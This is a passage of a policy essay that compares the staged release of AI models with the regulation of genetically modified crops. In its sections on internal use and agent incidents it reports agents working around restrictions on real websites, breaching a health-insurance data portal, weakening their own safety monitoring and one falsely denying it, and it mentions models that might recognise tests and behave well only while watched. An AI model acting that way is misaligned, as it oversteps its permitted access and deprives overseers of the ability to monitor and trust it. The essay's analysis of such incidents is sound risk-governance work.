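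The government's advisers accepted the maize result only for farms that managed the crop as farmers had in the trials. Ministers then offered to approve the maize, made by the German company Bayer, for the 2005 season on several conditions. Farmers would have to spray as in the trials or in some other way shown to be harmless. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with whatever replaced atrazine, and the GM industry would have to compensate neighbours whose crops lost value through gene flow. Levidow and Carr argue that this extended the experiment into commercial growing and made farmers' behaviour part of what was being tested.

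Bayer decided that a five-year-old variety wasn't worth selling on those terms and withdrew it. Government lawyers also found no clear basis in the directive for telling farmers how to spray. Belgium refused to let farmers grow Bayer's herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape. Its experts had drawn on the British findings and doubted that farmers could follow all the company's guidelines.

So bad results helped to stop the next step in two countries. Supporters of the crops objected that the trials had tested weedkillers, not genetic modification. That is true, but farmers buy the crop because it survives the weedkiller. The harm an AI model does also depends on how people use it. The developer of a hosted model can enforce conditions of use with filters and account checks, while a seed company can do little more than give farmers instructions.

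### GPT-2 and the meaning of a clean result

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages that resembled the sequence for crops. The model came in four sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February, then versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Because it was publishing weights, OpenAI couldn't take any version back. It could only decline to publish the next one, like Gans's planner when a release is irreversible.

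OpenAI judged each step itself. When it published the largest version, it reported in *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019) that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. In 2025, OpenAI attributed its caution to the idea that AGI would arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, who had been closely involved, objected to this account, and Nolan quotes him as saying that none of the caution was based on that idea. He considered the incremental release, "with lessons shared at each step", fully consistent with iterative deployment, and the sequence of four sizes supports him.

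Brundage was more concerned about what the new account implied for later models. He thought it set up a burden of proof under which people dismiss concerns as alarmist and developers keep shipping unless there is overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. European law instead puts the burden on a crop's developer, who has to provide evidence that the release will not cause harm. A release that goes well doesn't show that the caution was unnecessary, just as an uneventful field trial doesn't show that the trial was unnecessary. Experience should still inform how later releases are handled, as it does under the EU directive, which allows simpler procedures for types of GMO that regulators already know well from earlier releases.

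Nolan also points out that OpenAI's 2025 statement left out staged deployment. Staged deployment widens access to one model, while iterative deployment replaces that model with another. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He was not convinced that OpenAI's releases would meet those conditions. GMO regulators judge case by case, and von Kries and Winter explain that they can't apply risk information about one GMO to another without proper scrutiny. By that standard, the uneventful release of GPT-2 is evidence about that model's risks but only weak evidence about the risks of its successors.

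### Project Glasswing: a trial or a head start

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, but kept it off the market. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that only a consortium called Project Glasswing, whose members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model's abilities, the first time it had done so for a model it wasn't selling.

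Guerreiro and colleagues describe a limited trial to find out whether a system is harmful. Glasswing only partly fits that description, because Anthropic already thought Mythos Preview would be dangerous in the wrong hands. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described Glasswing's purpose as giving the software industry time to prepare. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

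The partners' work could show how many flaws the model finds and how quickly people can repair them, but little about what criminals would do with the model. The trial also had no next step for the model itself. WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview* quotes Anthropic as saying that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it hoped that customers would eventually use models of that class at scale.

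Glasswing was therefore mainly a head start for defenders. A head start reduces the damage a release can do as well as the uncertainty about it, and the economic models leave out the reduction in damage. In Gans's model, with the numbers used earlier for a reversible release, repairs that cut the damage from 4 to 2 would raise the highest acceptable risk of harm from about 39 to about 66 per cent. Crop regulators seldom have this option, because nobody can make wild plants less vulnerable to a transgene in advance.

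The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts and what defenders can do with it. On June 9, about nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that it said sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). That month the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but it was unclear how much finding them had improved in practice. Defenders mostly need help finding flaws, so they may have gained less from the nine weeks than the announcement suggested.

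### Who decides when a model moves on

OpenAI now has a sequence that looks much like the one for crops. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, with a review before each move. During research, the model stays in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, without live internet access. Staff then use it under close monitoring. At public release, the company adds safeguards against large-scale misuse.

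OpenAI has also moved towards putting the burden of proof on the developer. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI described that as an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make such cases equally rigorous for AI.

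The developer still judges its own evidence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes an arrangement in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate the alignment of the company's models and the safeguards and monitoring around them. These evaluations should improve the evidence, but European law would not let a seed company approve its own field trial, even if it had consulted independent ecologists.

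OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Recital 24 contains no such exception. The exception has some logic, because holding a model back protects people less if an equally dangerous one is already available, but it gives the least careful developer some influence over the others.

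These company rules are becoming part of public oversight. Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. They note that new legislation increasingly treats the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account.

Bad results have at least temporarily stopped OpenAI from taking the next step. In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had paused staff access to its long-running model. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs, which is the approach recital 24 sets out for crop developers.

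In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave a model the company's highest rating for cybersecurity danger, Critical, for the first time. The rating meant that the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening its safeguards rather than ruling out release. The British government also responded to the maize trials by adding conditions, but it imposed them on Bayer, whereas OpenAI set its own.

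The US government has also started to act as an outside judge. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. But OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had already released. Lawfare (October 2026) called this arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

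The government has more power here than the word "voluntary" suggests, but outsiders can't easily tell how it uses that power. The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose how the framework works. A developer that doesn't know what counts as a bad result can't prepare for one, and the public can't check whether one has been ignored. Thirty days is also short for a new kind of system, given that APHIS allows itself 120 days to review a permit for a single field trial.

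### Is staff use already a release?

Government access shortly before public release does not cover the earlier period when only the developer's staff use a model. Whether this internal use resembles a greenhouse trial or an open-field trial depends on containment. The European Union's directive defines deliberate release by the lack of confinement, regardless of who owns the field. By analogy, a model that employees use inside a sandbox is still in the greenhouse, but a model that can act on the open internet has left it, even if only employees can give it instructions.

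The incidents of 2026 show that the definition matters in practice. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The people who ran those sites were not Anthropic's customers and had not agreed to take part in a test.

Staff use of a model is still closer to a crop trial on a fenced plot than to the sale of seed. But such a trial is legally a release too, and in Europe it needs an authority's consent. Some of OpenAI's rules also apply before public release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers some internal deployments, and its rules for a Critical model require safeguards during development even if the company never plans to release it.

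Prompt reporting matters at this stage because outsiders may not know they are dealing with an experiment. APHIS gives crop developers 24 hours from discovering an escape to report it in writing. Fortune (October 2026) reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* that Philadelphia's police learned about a false tip from one of Anthropic's models two months after the model sent it. Part of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic noticed, so a reporting deadline alone would not have been enough.

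Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models without it. Both companies have in effect moved their models back into the greenhouse. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like the conditions in which customers will use the models.

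## What release reveals that tests miss

Even a realistic test can miss rare harms if it is too small. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 trial sessions with a model and none of them causes harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of n harmless sessions is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when np reaches about 3. After n harmless sessions, the developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is no higher than about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 harmless sessions, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300 harmful sessions a day for a hosted model that handles a million sessions daily. To bring the limit down to one a day, the developer would need three million harmless sessions.

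Field trials are much smaller. If researchers watch 66 fields and see nothing go wrong, a problem could still affect more than 4 per cent of fields. They would have a more than even chance of missing a problem that strikes one field in a hundred.

The rule also assumes that trial sessions resemble real ones and that somebody would notice the harm. If monitors catch only one harmful session in ten, a million sessions without an alarm could still include up to about 30 harmful ones, not 3. Developers also use red teams, people who attack a model to find its faults. A red team can find a rare fault much sooner than random sessions would, but it picks unusual requests, so its results don't show how often customers will run into the fault.

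### Harms that repetition doesn't find

Some harms would not show up in small tests, however many were run. One field without weeds hardly matters to birds that can feed next door, but a whole county of such fields might. Similarly, one job applicant who uses a model to write a cover letter gains a small advantage, but if every applicant does it, employers learn less from all the letters.

Users also change what a technology can do. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, point out that people find ways to improve a model after its release, for example by connecting it to other software. They imagine a company that raises the number of requests customers may send each hour. The model stays the same, but autonomous programs that use it, which used to stall after a few minutes, become practical. Some people then use them for espionage. A test of the model before that change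 would have missed the danger.

O'Brien and colleagues add that a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A field trial of crops can be too small or too short to reveal a risk, but the plants can't recognise the trial and change how they grow.

Release also exposes models to situations that nobody thought to test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery when it released a 2025 update to GPT-4o that turned out to flatter its users. A better list of scenarios to test would have helped, which suggests that developers could find some of these problems before release by thinking harder about what might go wrong.

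### Two halves of a field

Britain's Farm-Scale Evaluations, the trials of GM crops that survive weedkillers, show how much researchers can learn from a release designed for that purpose. *An introduction to the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* describes the plan, which was to test whether managing the GM crops affects weeds and invertebrates differently from managing conventional ones. The researchers randomly chose which half of each field would get the GM variety, and commercial farmers managed both halves as they would have for sale.

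The ecologist G. R. Squire, who worked on the trials, explained the reasoning in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops*. Most experimenters try to remove differences between sites and years, but this team kept them because it wanted results that would hold on real farms. It calculated that it would need 60 to 75 fields per crop to detect an effect despite the variation. Opponents attacked the design in public, and some destroyed crops, but Squire said the study lost very little data to the damage.

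Heard, Hawes and colleagues (2003), in *Weeds in fields with contrasting conventional and genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*, found that weeds in beet and spring oilseed rape had between one-third and one-sixth as much mass on the GM halves as on the conventional halves, and dropped correspondingly fewer seeds. The soil afterwards held about 20 per cent fewer weed seeds. In maize, by contrast, the GM halves had 82 per cent more weed mass late in the season, and the weeds there dropped 87 per cent more seeds.

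The results depended on when researchers measured. Early in the season, the GM halves of the beet and rape fields had more weeds, because farmers spray conventional crops around sowing but can spray GM ones later. After farmers first sprayed the GM crops, those halves had fewer weeds. Researchers who stopped measuring in late spring would have concluded that GM beet increased weeds.

Haughton, Champion and colleagues (2003), in *Invertebrate responses to the management of genetically modified herbicide–tolerant and conventional spring crops*, counted insects and related animals at 66 beet, 68 maize and 67 spring rape sites. They found fewer butterflies in GM beet and rape and fewer bees in GM beet than in the conventional crops, but more springtails, tiny animals that feed on dead matter, in all three GM crops. They cautioned that the bees and butterflies may have fed elsewhere. Trials on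 half-fields couldn't show whether their populations would shrink, because that depended on how much of the landscape lost its flowers.

The UK Parliament briefing *GM Farm Trials* had raised another limitation in 2000. Researchers assessed each field over a single growing season, but farmers rotate crops over about four years and might plant several herbicide-tolerant crops in a row. If each planting left 20 per cent fewer seeds than a conventional crop, four plantings would leave about 41 per cent as many. Researchers did not measure this cumulative effect in the trials. In a statement reprinted in SeedQuest's *Farm-scale evaluation results* (2004), the government's advisers agreed with the crops' supporters that the trials had tested weedkillers. They would have expected similar results from conventionally bred crops that tolerated the same weedkillers.

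Britain's field trials of herbicide-tolerant crops taught something that much larger releases had not. American farmers had planted these crops since 1996, over millions of hectares, but Squire says that nobody in the countries already growing them had carried out large-scale ecological studies of harm and benefit. Britain made the missing comparison with conventional crops in about 200 fields, before anyone there grew the herbicide-tolerant ones commercially. This complicates the premise that release brings harms to light. The trials were legally releases too, so they support planting crops outdoors to learn about their risks, but not selling them for that purpose.

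### An alarm from the laboratory

Farmers were already planting Bt maize, which produces its own insecticide, when a laboratory experiment suggested that its pollen could harm monarch butterflies. In 1999 the entomologist John Losey and colleagues dusted maize pollen onto milkweed, the only food of monarch caterpillars. After four days, caterpillars on leaves with Bt pollen had survived at little more than half the rate of the others. The result was partly foreseeable, since Bt proteins are meant to kill caterpillars. But *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* explains that American regulators had mainly considered endangered butterflies, such as the Karner blue, and monarchs were common.

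The study showed that the pollen could do harm, but not how much of it caterpillars would eat outdoors. Government and industry then paid for two years of joint research. Richard Hellmich, one of the scientists involved, summarised the exposure findings in Farm and Dairy's *Bt corn not a threat to monarchs*. Milkweed leaves inside maize fields carried an average of about 170 grains of Bt pollen per square centimetre. The lowest dose with an observable effect was 1,000 grains, and caterpillars would encounter that dose less than 1 per cent of the time.

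One type of Bt maize, event 176, was more harmful. Lewis, Hellmich and colleagues, including Losey, tested it alongside two other types in *Assessing the impact of Cry1Ab-expressing corn pollen on monarch butterfly larvae* (2001). Young caterpillars gained 18 per cent less weight after a dose of only about 22 grains of event 176 pollen, far below the average in the fields. Farmers planted little of this type, and it soon left the market. *Impact of Bt corn pollen on monarch butterfly populations* (2001) concluded that the common commercial types had a negligible effect on monarchs.

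That judgment rested on the low toxicity of most pollen, the share of monarchs that feed near maize, and the share of maize that was Bt, then 19 per cent in North America. Bt maize's share has since risen above 80 per cent in the United States. The finding about toxicity still holds at that scale, but an estimate of harm to a whole population depends on how widely the organism has been released.

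The laboratory work identified a risk worth studying but overstated it, and field research corrected the estimate. That research required milkweed and pollen outdoors, but it did not require a fifth of the continent's maize to be GM. Meanwhile, researchers paid less attention to another way GM crops might harm monarchs. Farmers who grow herbicide-tolerant crops can kill the milkweed when they spray their fields.

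### Insects that adapt

Pest resistance is a better example of something that small trials can't measure. An insect population exposed to Bt crops will evolve resistance if a few insects carry genes that let them survive. A small trial puts almost no pressure on the population, because nearly all the insects grow up on ordinary plants nearby. Entomologists knew resistance was possible, since a moth that attacks cabbages had already evolved it on farms in Hawaii where growers sprayed Bt. But they couldn't know how quickly or where it would happen with Bt crops.

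The main defence against resistance was a refuge, an area of plants without the Bt gene. Suppose resistance is recessive, meaning that an insect survives on Bt plants only if it inherits the resistant version of a gene from both parents. If one in a thousand copies of the gene is resistant, one insect in a million has two resistant copies. If there are two million larvae in refuges and eight million on Bt plants, about eight of those on Bt plants survive, and the refuge insects outnumber them 250,000 to one. The survivors will therefore almost certainly mate with susceptible insects, and their offspring, with only one resistant copy, will die on Bt plants. But if one copy is enough to survive, about 16,000 larvae on Bt plants survive in the first generation, and many of their offspring do too.

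In *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops*, Tabashnik, Fabrick and Carrière (2023) reviewed the first 25 years of Bt crops using 73 cases, each covering one pest species' response to one Bt toxin in one country. By 2020, resistance had made the crop less effective in 26 cases, up from three in 2005. In 17 others, insects had become genetically less susceptible but the crop still worked. In the remaining 30, susceptibility had not declined. The conditions they expected to keep insects susceptible included abundant refuges, recessive resistance and plants that produce several toxins.

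In Arizona, farmers planted refuges, and the pink bollworm, a caterpillar that eats cotton, stayed susceptible to Bt cotton for a decade. A programme that also released sterile moths then eliminated it there. In India, few farmers planted refuges and the bollworm became resistant. The two places differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it fits the theory that refuges delay resistance. Refuges have delayed resistance less in the corn earworm in the United States, where Bt plants don't reliably kill insects with a single resistance gene.

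The case for learning by release is strong here, because only large-scale planting could show how pests would respond over many years. But regulators had a theory before the release, based a safeguard on it and required companies to monitor insects for resistance. People who try to get around a model's safeguards also adapt, and they can share a working method as soon as they find one.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (2016) reviewed the wider record for the United States in *Genetically Engineered Crops*. The committee found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on the market posed different risks to human health from conventional crops, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. But it called the evolution of resistance in insects and weeds a major agricultural problem, and reported that researchers still disagreed about whether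 weedkiller use had contributed to the monarchs' decline.

For health, the committee compared disease patterns in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they mostly hadn't. It found no differences it could attribute to the food. Nobody had planned this comparison, and other differences between the two regions could hide a small effect. Still, it was possible only because one region hadn't widely adopted GM food. AI has no comparable group, since people in most countries began using the same models at about the same time.

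### What people did with GPT-3

Before OpenAI gave outside developers access to its text generator GPT-3, it worried most about political disinformation. In 2022, it reported that other misuses had taken up more attention than expected, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. People listing dangers with elections in mind would easily have missed these.

OpenAI also tested one of its precautions. It had limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once because past propaganda campaigns had used long articles. When it piloted longer outputs, it found that the limit made little difference to violations of its rules, and it came to think that short posts amplifying misleading material might be the greater risk. This is the best evidence in the account because OpenAI tested a theory by changing one thing.

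The rest is harder to interpret because OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and clumsy spammers are easier to detect than careful government agencies. In 2024 the company reported that covert influence campaigns had used its later models, so its original fear of such campaigns had some basis.

### Agents that work around restrictions

By 2026, the surprises concerned what models did as well as what people did with them. OpenAI had published 19 cases of agent misbehaviour, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026). In one, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The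 Australian government did not learn of the June breach until September.

Anthropic's October report on unintended actions described similar behaviour on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

These cases, like the failures of OpenAI's long-running model, support the claim that laboratory tests miss things, but they don't show that the public has to take part. Anthropic's incidents came from its own evaluations and internal use, where contact with the live internet exposed the behaviour without a large number of customers. A closed copy of the internet might have exposed some of it too, if it included the kinds of barriers Claude met on real sites.

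Outsiders can't tell from 19 published cases how common such behaviour is without also knowing how many tasks the agents attempted and what share of failures the company noticed. Two further cases make that share especially uncertain because they involve agents interfering with monitoring, which ecologists don't have to worry about when they trap beetles to count them. ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one had falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might merely have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

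### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can answer some questions about risk without waiting to see what the public does. One is whether AI helps untrained people carry out potentially dangerous biological work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a Massachusetts laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

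The volunteers worked without guidance on tasks that simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that scientists use to carry genes. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, 68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent, though chance could explain the gap. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also tended to get further through the steps, even when they did not finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

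This was surprising because the models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge. As with the monarchs, the simpler test had suggested more danger than the realistic one did. Hong and colleagues think novices may not have known what to ask or when an answer was wrong. The models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences, for example.

The result does not prove that AI gives no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. Given the actual success rate in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. This corresponds roughly to λ in the earlier example, the laboratory's chance of finding a harm. At a prior risk of 25 per cent, waiting for such a trial would be better than an irreversible release,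 but not better than a release the developer could half reverse.

The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. They used models from families already on the market, with the safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, switched off. The design did not require a public release, since a developer could give an unreleased model to 77 supervised volunteers in the same way. A larger trial would fix the lack of statistical power but would not reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

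### Which releases were experiments

Krohn and Weyer give three conditions for calling something outside the laboratory an experiment. Someone must state hypotheses about what will happen, the situation must allow them to be tested, with controlled variation and arrangements for observing the effects, and organised research must connect the work to scientific institutions. Without that research, they prefer to speak of "hazardous evolutionary changes". No single actor has to plan for all three conditions, so a commercial release can become an experiment if others study it properly.

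| Release or trial | Hypothesis | Variation and observation | Organised research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm-Scale Evaluations | GM crop management has no different effect on wildlife | Random half-fields, repeated sampling | Consortium of public research centres |
| Early herbicide-tolerant crops abroad | None tested at large scale for wildlife | No large-scale comparison | Little on this question |
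| Bt crops | Refuges delay resistance | Refuges varied by country, not at random; insects sampled | Entomologists in many countries |
| GPT-3 through the API | People will use it for disinformation | Monitoring of use; a pilot with longer outputs | Mostly the developer's own staff |
| Hong and colleagues' trial | AI helps novices do laboratory work | Random groups, blind assessment | Registered plan, independent ethics review |

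By this standard, much of what developers call learning from deployment is closer to keeping a good accident log. Such logs are valuable, and airlines have become safer by studying crashes. But they include only failures serious enough for someone to record, and they have no comparison group.

Developers of hosted models could test safeguards much better than they do now, and more easily than seed companies can test crops. They can give a new safeguard to a random half of their users and compare the results within days, whereas the British researchers needed three seasons and farmers willing to split their fields. Software companies already test new features this way. But some harms fall on people who aren't users, and a developer can't fairly assign strangers who haven't consented to the group that receives more scam messages.

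Release also tests whether people use a product as instructed, the concern behind the conditions on Bayer's maize. Levidow and Carr mention another case, a hormone that makes cows produce more milk. Veterinary experts judged it safe on the assumption that farmers would always use it under specified conditions. An AI developer that relies on its terms of use makes the same kind of assumption, and could state it before release as a hypothesis about how many users will break them.

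### What each side can observe

The developer of a hosted model can keep a record of requests and answers, so it can know far more about its users than any seed company knows about its farmers. But the record doesn't show what happens outside the conversation. It may include a request for a persuasive email, but not whether the email deceived anyone or what the user could have done without the model. Hong and colleagues had both the conversations and the laboratory results, and found that people who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Someone with only the logs might easily have taken heavy use as a sign that the models helped substantially.

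An ecologist can count the butterflies in a field of crops but may know little about how the farmer sprayed it. Surveys also cover only the places and species that researchers choose. The environmental group GeneWatch complained that the Farm-Scale Evaluations left out earthworms and soil microbes. The researchers reasonably replied that they could not measure every species on a farm.

A legal duty to monitor doesn't guarantee useful information either. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews the yearly monitoring reports on MON 810, a Bt maize and the only GM crop that farmers grow commercially in the EU. EFSA's *Assessment of the 2022 post‐market environmental monitoring report* noted that the company's report contained no specific information for assessing harm to non-pest butterflies and moths. A year later, EFSA's *Assessment of the 2023 post‐market environmental monitoring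 report* still described the risk to highly sensitive species as hypothetical. After two decades of planting, nobody had identified such a species, mainly because researchers had tested so few, although laboratory tests could supply the missing information.

A developer that publishes a model's weights sees neither the sessions people run nor most of their results. A website can count downloads, but one download may lead to a thousand copies or to none. Outside researchers can study the model itself, often more thoroughly than a hosted one, and victims or the police may trace some harm back to it. The rule of three's limit of 3/n applies only if someone would notice every harmful session. If the chance of noticing one is s, the limit becomes 3/(ns), which grows as s approaches zero until it no longer rules out any rate of harm. A year without reports of harm from published weights may therefore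 mean that they are safe, or only that nobody could see what people did with them.

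## Recalling a genetically modified crop

Detecting a harm helps only if someone can act on it. To recall a genetically modified crop, people must find the plants, distinguish them from similar unmodified plants, and remove them faster than they grow back.

Removal works only if crews destroy plants faster than the surviving plants replace them. Suppose crews destroy a share f of the plants each year, and each plant they miss leaves r plants the next year. The population shrinks only if r(1 − f) is less than 1. If r is 5, crews that find 90 per cent of the plants halve the population every year, and would reduce 500 plants to one in about nine years. If they find only 75 per cent, the population grows by a quarter every year. Removal takes longer if seeds lie dormant in the soil.

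### The bentgrass escape

Creeping bentgrass is a fine-leaved grass used on many golf greens. In the 1990s the American companies Scotts and Monsanto began developing a version that survives glyphosate, the weedkiller sold as Roundup, so that greenkeepers could spray a whole green and kill only the weeds. In 2002, while the government still regulated the grass as experimental, farmers planted 162 hectares of it for seed near Madras in Jefferson County, Oregon. The state had set up a control area of 4,500 hectares around the fields and required a minimum distance between the crop and compatible grasses. The area was irrigated land surrounded by sagebrush, well away from the valley that produces nearly all American bentgrass seed.

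The grass was still hard to confine. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith explain in *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass and hybridization* (2017) that it lives for years, sheds its pollen into the wind, spreads by tiny seeds and creeping stems, and crosses with related grasses that already grew in the area. Carol Mallory-Smith, a weed scientist at Oregon State University, told High Country News for *Little weed, big problem* (2018) that she had warned APHIS about this. In her view, permitting the seed fields amounted to deregulating the grass.

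The fields flowered in June 2003. For *Evidence for landscape-level, pollen-mediated gene flow from genetically modified creeping bentgrass*, Watrud, Lee and colleagues (2004) collected seed from ordinary bentgrass plants used as pollen traps and from related grasses already growing in the area. They grew the seed in a greenhouse and sprayed the seedlings with glyphosate. Seedlings with the transgene came from 75 of the 138 trap plants, the farthest 21 kilometres away, and from 29 of the 69 resident plants, up to 14 kilometres away. Most of the gene flow was downwind and within two kilometres. Only about 1 per cent of bentgrass pollen is still alive two hours after release, but a wind of 11 kilometres an hour can carry it 21 kilometres in that time.

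In August, two windstorms blew cut grass full of ripe seed off the fields. Scotts stopped growing the crop after that harvest, and from 2004 APHIS required it to look for escaped plants and remove them. SeedQuest's *USDA assesses The Scotts Company, LLC $500,000 civil penalty* (2007), which reprints the government's announcement, mentions an earlier allegation that Scotts had failed to report the escape. In a 2007 settlement, the company agreed to pay $500,000, the most the law allowed, and to hold three public workshops for other developers on good practice.

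The transgene spread more through seed than through pollen. In 2003, 2.7 per cent of the seedlings that Zapiola and Mallory-Smith grew from ordinary creeping bentgrass were transgenic, and by 2006 they found none. Yet in 2006, 62 per cent of the established creeping bentgrass plants they tested around Madras carried the transgene. They attribute the difference mainly to seed and partly to glyphosate. Farmers and irrigation staff usually controlled weeds along the canals by spraying glyphosate, which killed ordinary bentgrass but spared the engineered plants that Scotts was trying to remove.

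Crews also had trouble recognising the plants. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith confirmed 82 transgenic hybrids among seedlings from redtop, a related grass, and another hybrid with rabbitfoot grass, from a different genus. Hybrids may not look like bentgrass, so a crew that goes by appearance can miss them. A test strip can identify the engineered grass from a few crushed leaves, but someone has to suspect the plant before they would test it.

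A second escape went unnoticed for years. Farmers had also grown the grass for seed in Canyon County, Idaho, where the trials ended in 2006 and workers destroyed the plants. In 2010, landowners across the Snake River in Malheur County, Oregon, found that Roundup no longer killed the grass in their ditches. Nobody had held a trial in that county, and the grass had probably come from the Idaho fields. By then it grew in large mats through the irrigation system. In summer, when the ditches were full and the grass flowered, crews had no alternative to Roundup, the only weedkiller approved for use near water.

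### How the bentgrass clean-up ended

APHIS's *The Scotts Company and Monsanto Company Petition (15-300-01p)* (2016), the official environmental impact statement, reports that years of work had made the grass much rarer but that eradication "has proven elusive". In spring 2015, Scotts found 624 plants in about 72,500 hectares across the three counties, including 478 in Malheur County and 116 in Jefferson County. A year later, the count had fallen slightly to 424 in Malheur but risen to 441 in Jefferson, according to Blue Mountain Eagle's *Where uncertainty grows* (2016). The rise could be due to better searching rather than more plants.

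By then, Scotts no longer planned to sell the grass and had destroyed its commercial seed stock. Scotts and Monsanto asked APHIS to stop regulating the grass anyway, and in January 2017 APHIS did. Critics suspected the companies wanted to escape liability. The agency argued that it had to agree, because its rules let it refuse only if a plant is a "plant pest", a category meant for things such as insects, microbes and parasitic plants that injure other plants. Being a troublesome weed isn't enough. APHIS had never refused any of the 127 petitions before it.

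Wayne Parrott, a biotechnology expert at the University of Georgia, thought the agency had no choice, while Mallory-Smith called the decision "a total whitewash". Parrott is probably right about the rules, but they left the neighbours to pay much of the cost. Under a 2015 agreement with APHIS, Scotts promised not to sell the grass, to keep controlling it for three years and to give technical advice until 2023. After the summer of 2018 it no longer had to pay for removal, which reportedly cost $250,000 a year, half the amount of the fine.

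Malheur County had meanwhile declared the grass a noxious weed, so landowners there had to remove it from their property. The philosopher Zoë Robaey describes a similar problem in *Gone with the Wind* (2016). She proposes that whoever owns a genetically modified seed is responsible for preventing it from doing harm, but recognises that spreading seeds complicate this, because their new owners never chose them and may not know they have them. In Malheur County, the new owners became legally responsible once they knew the grass was on their land.

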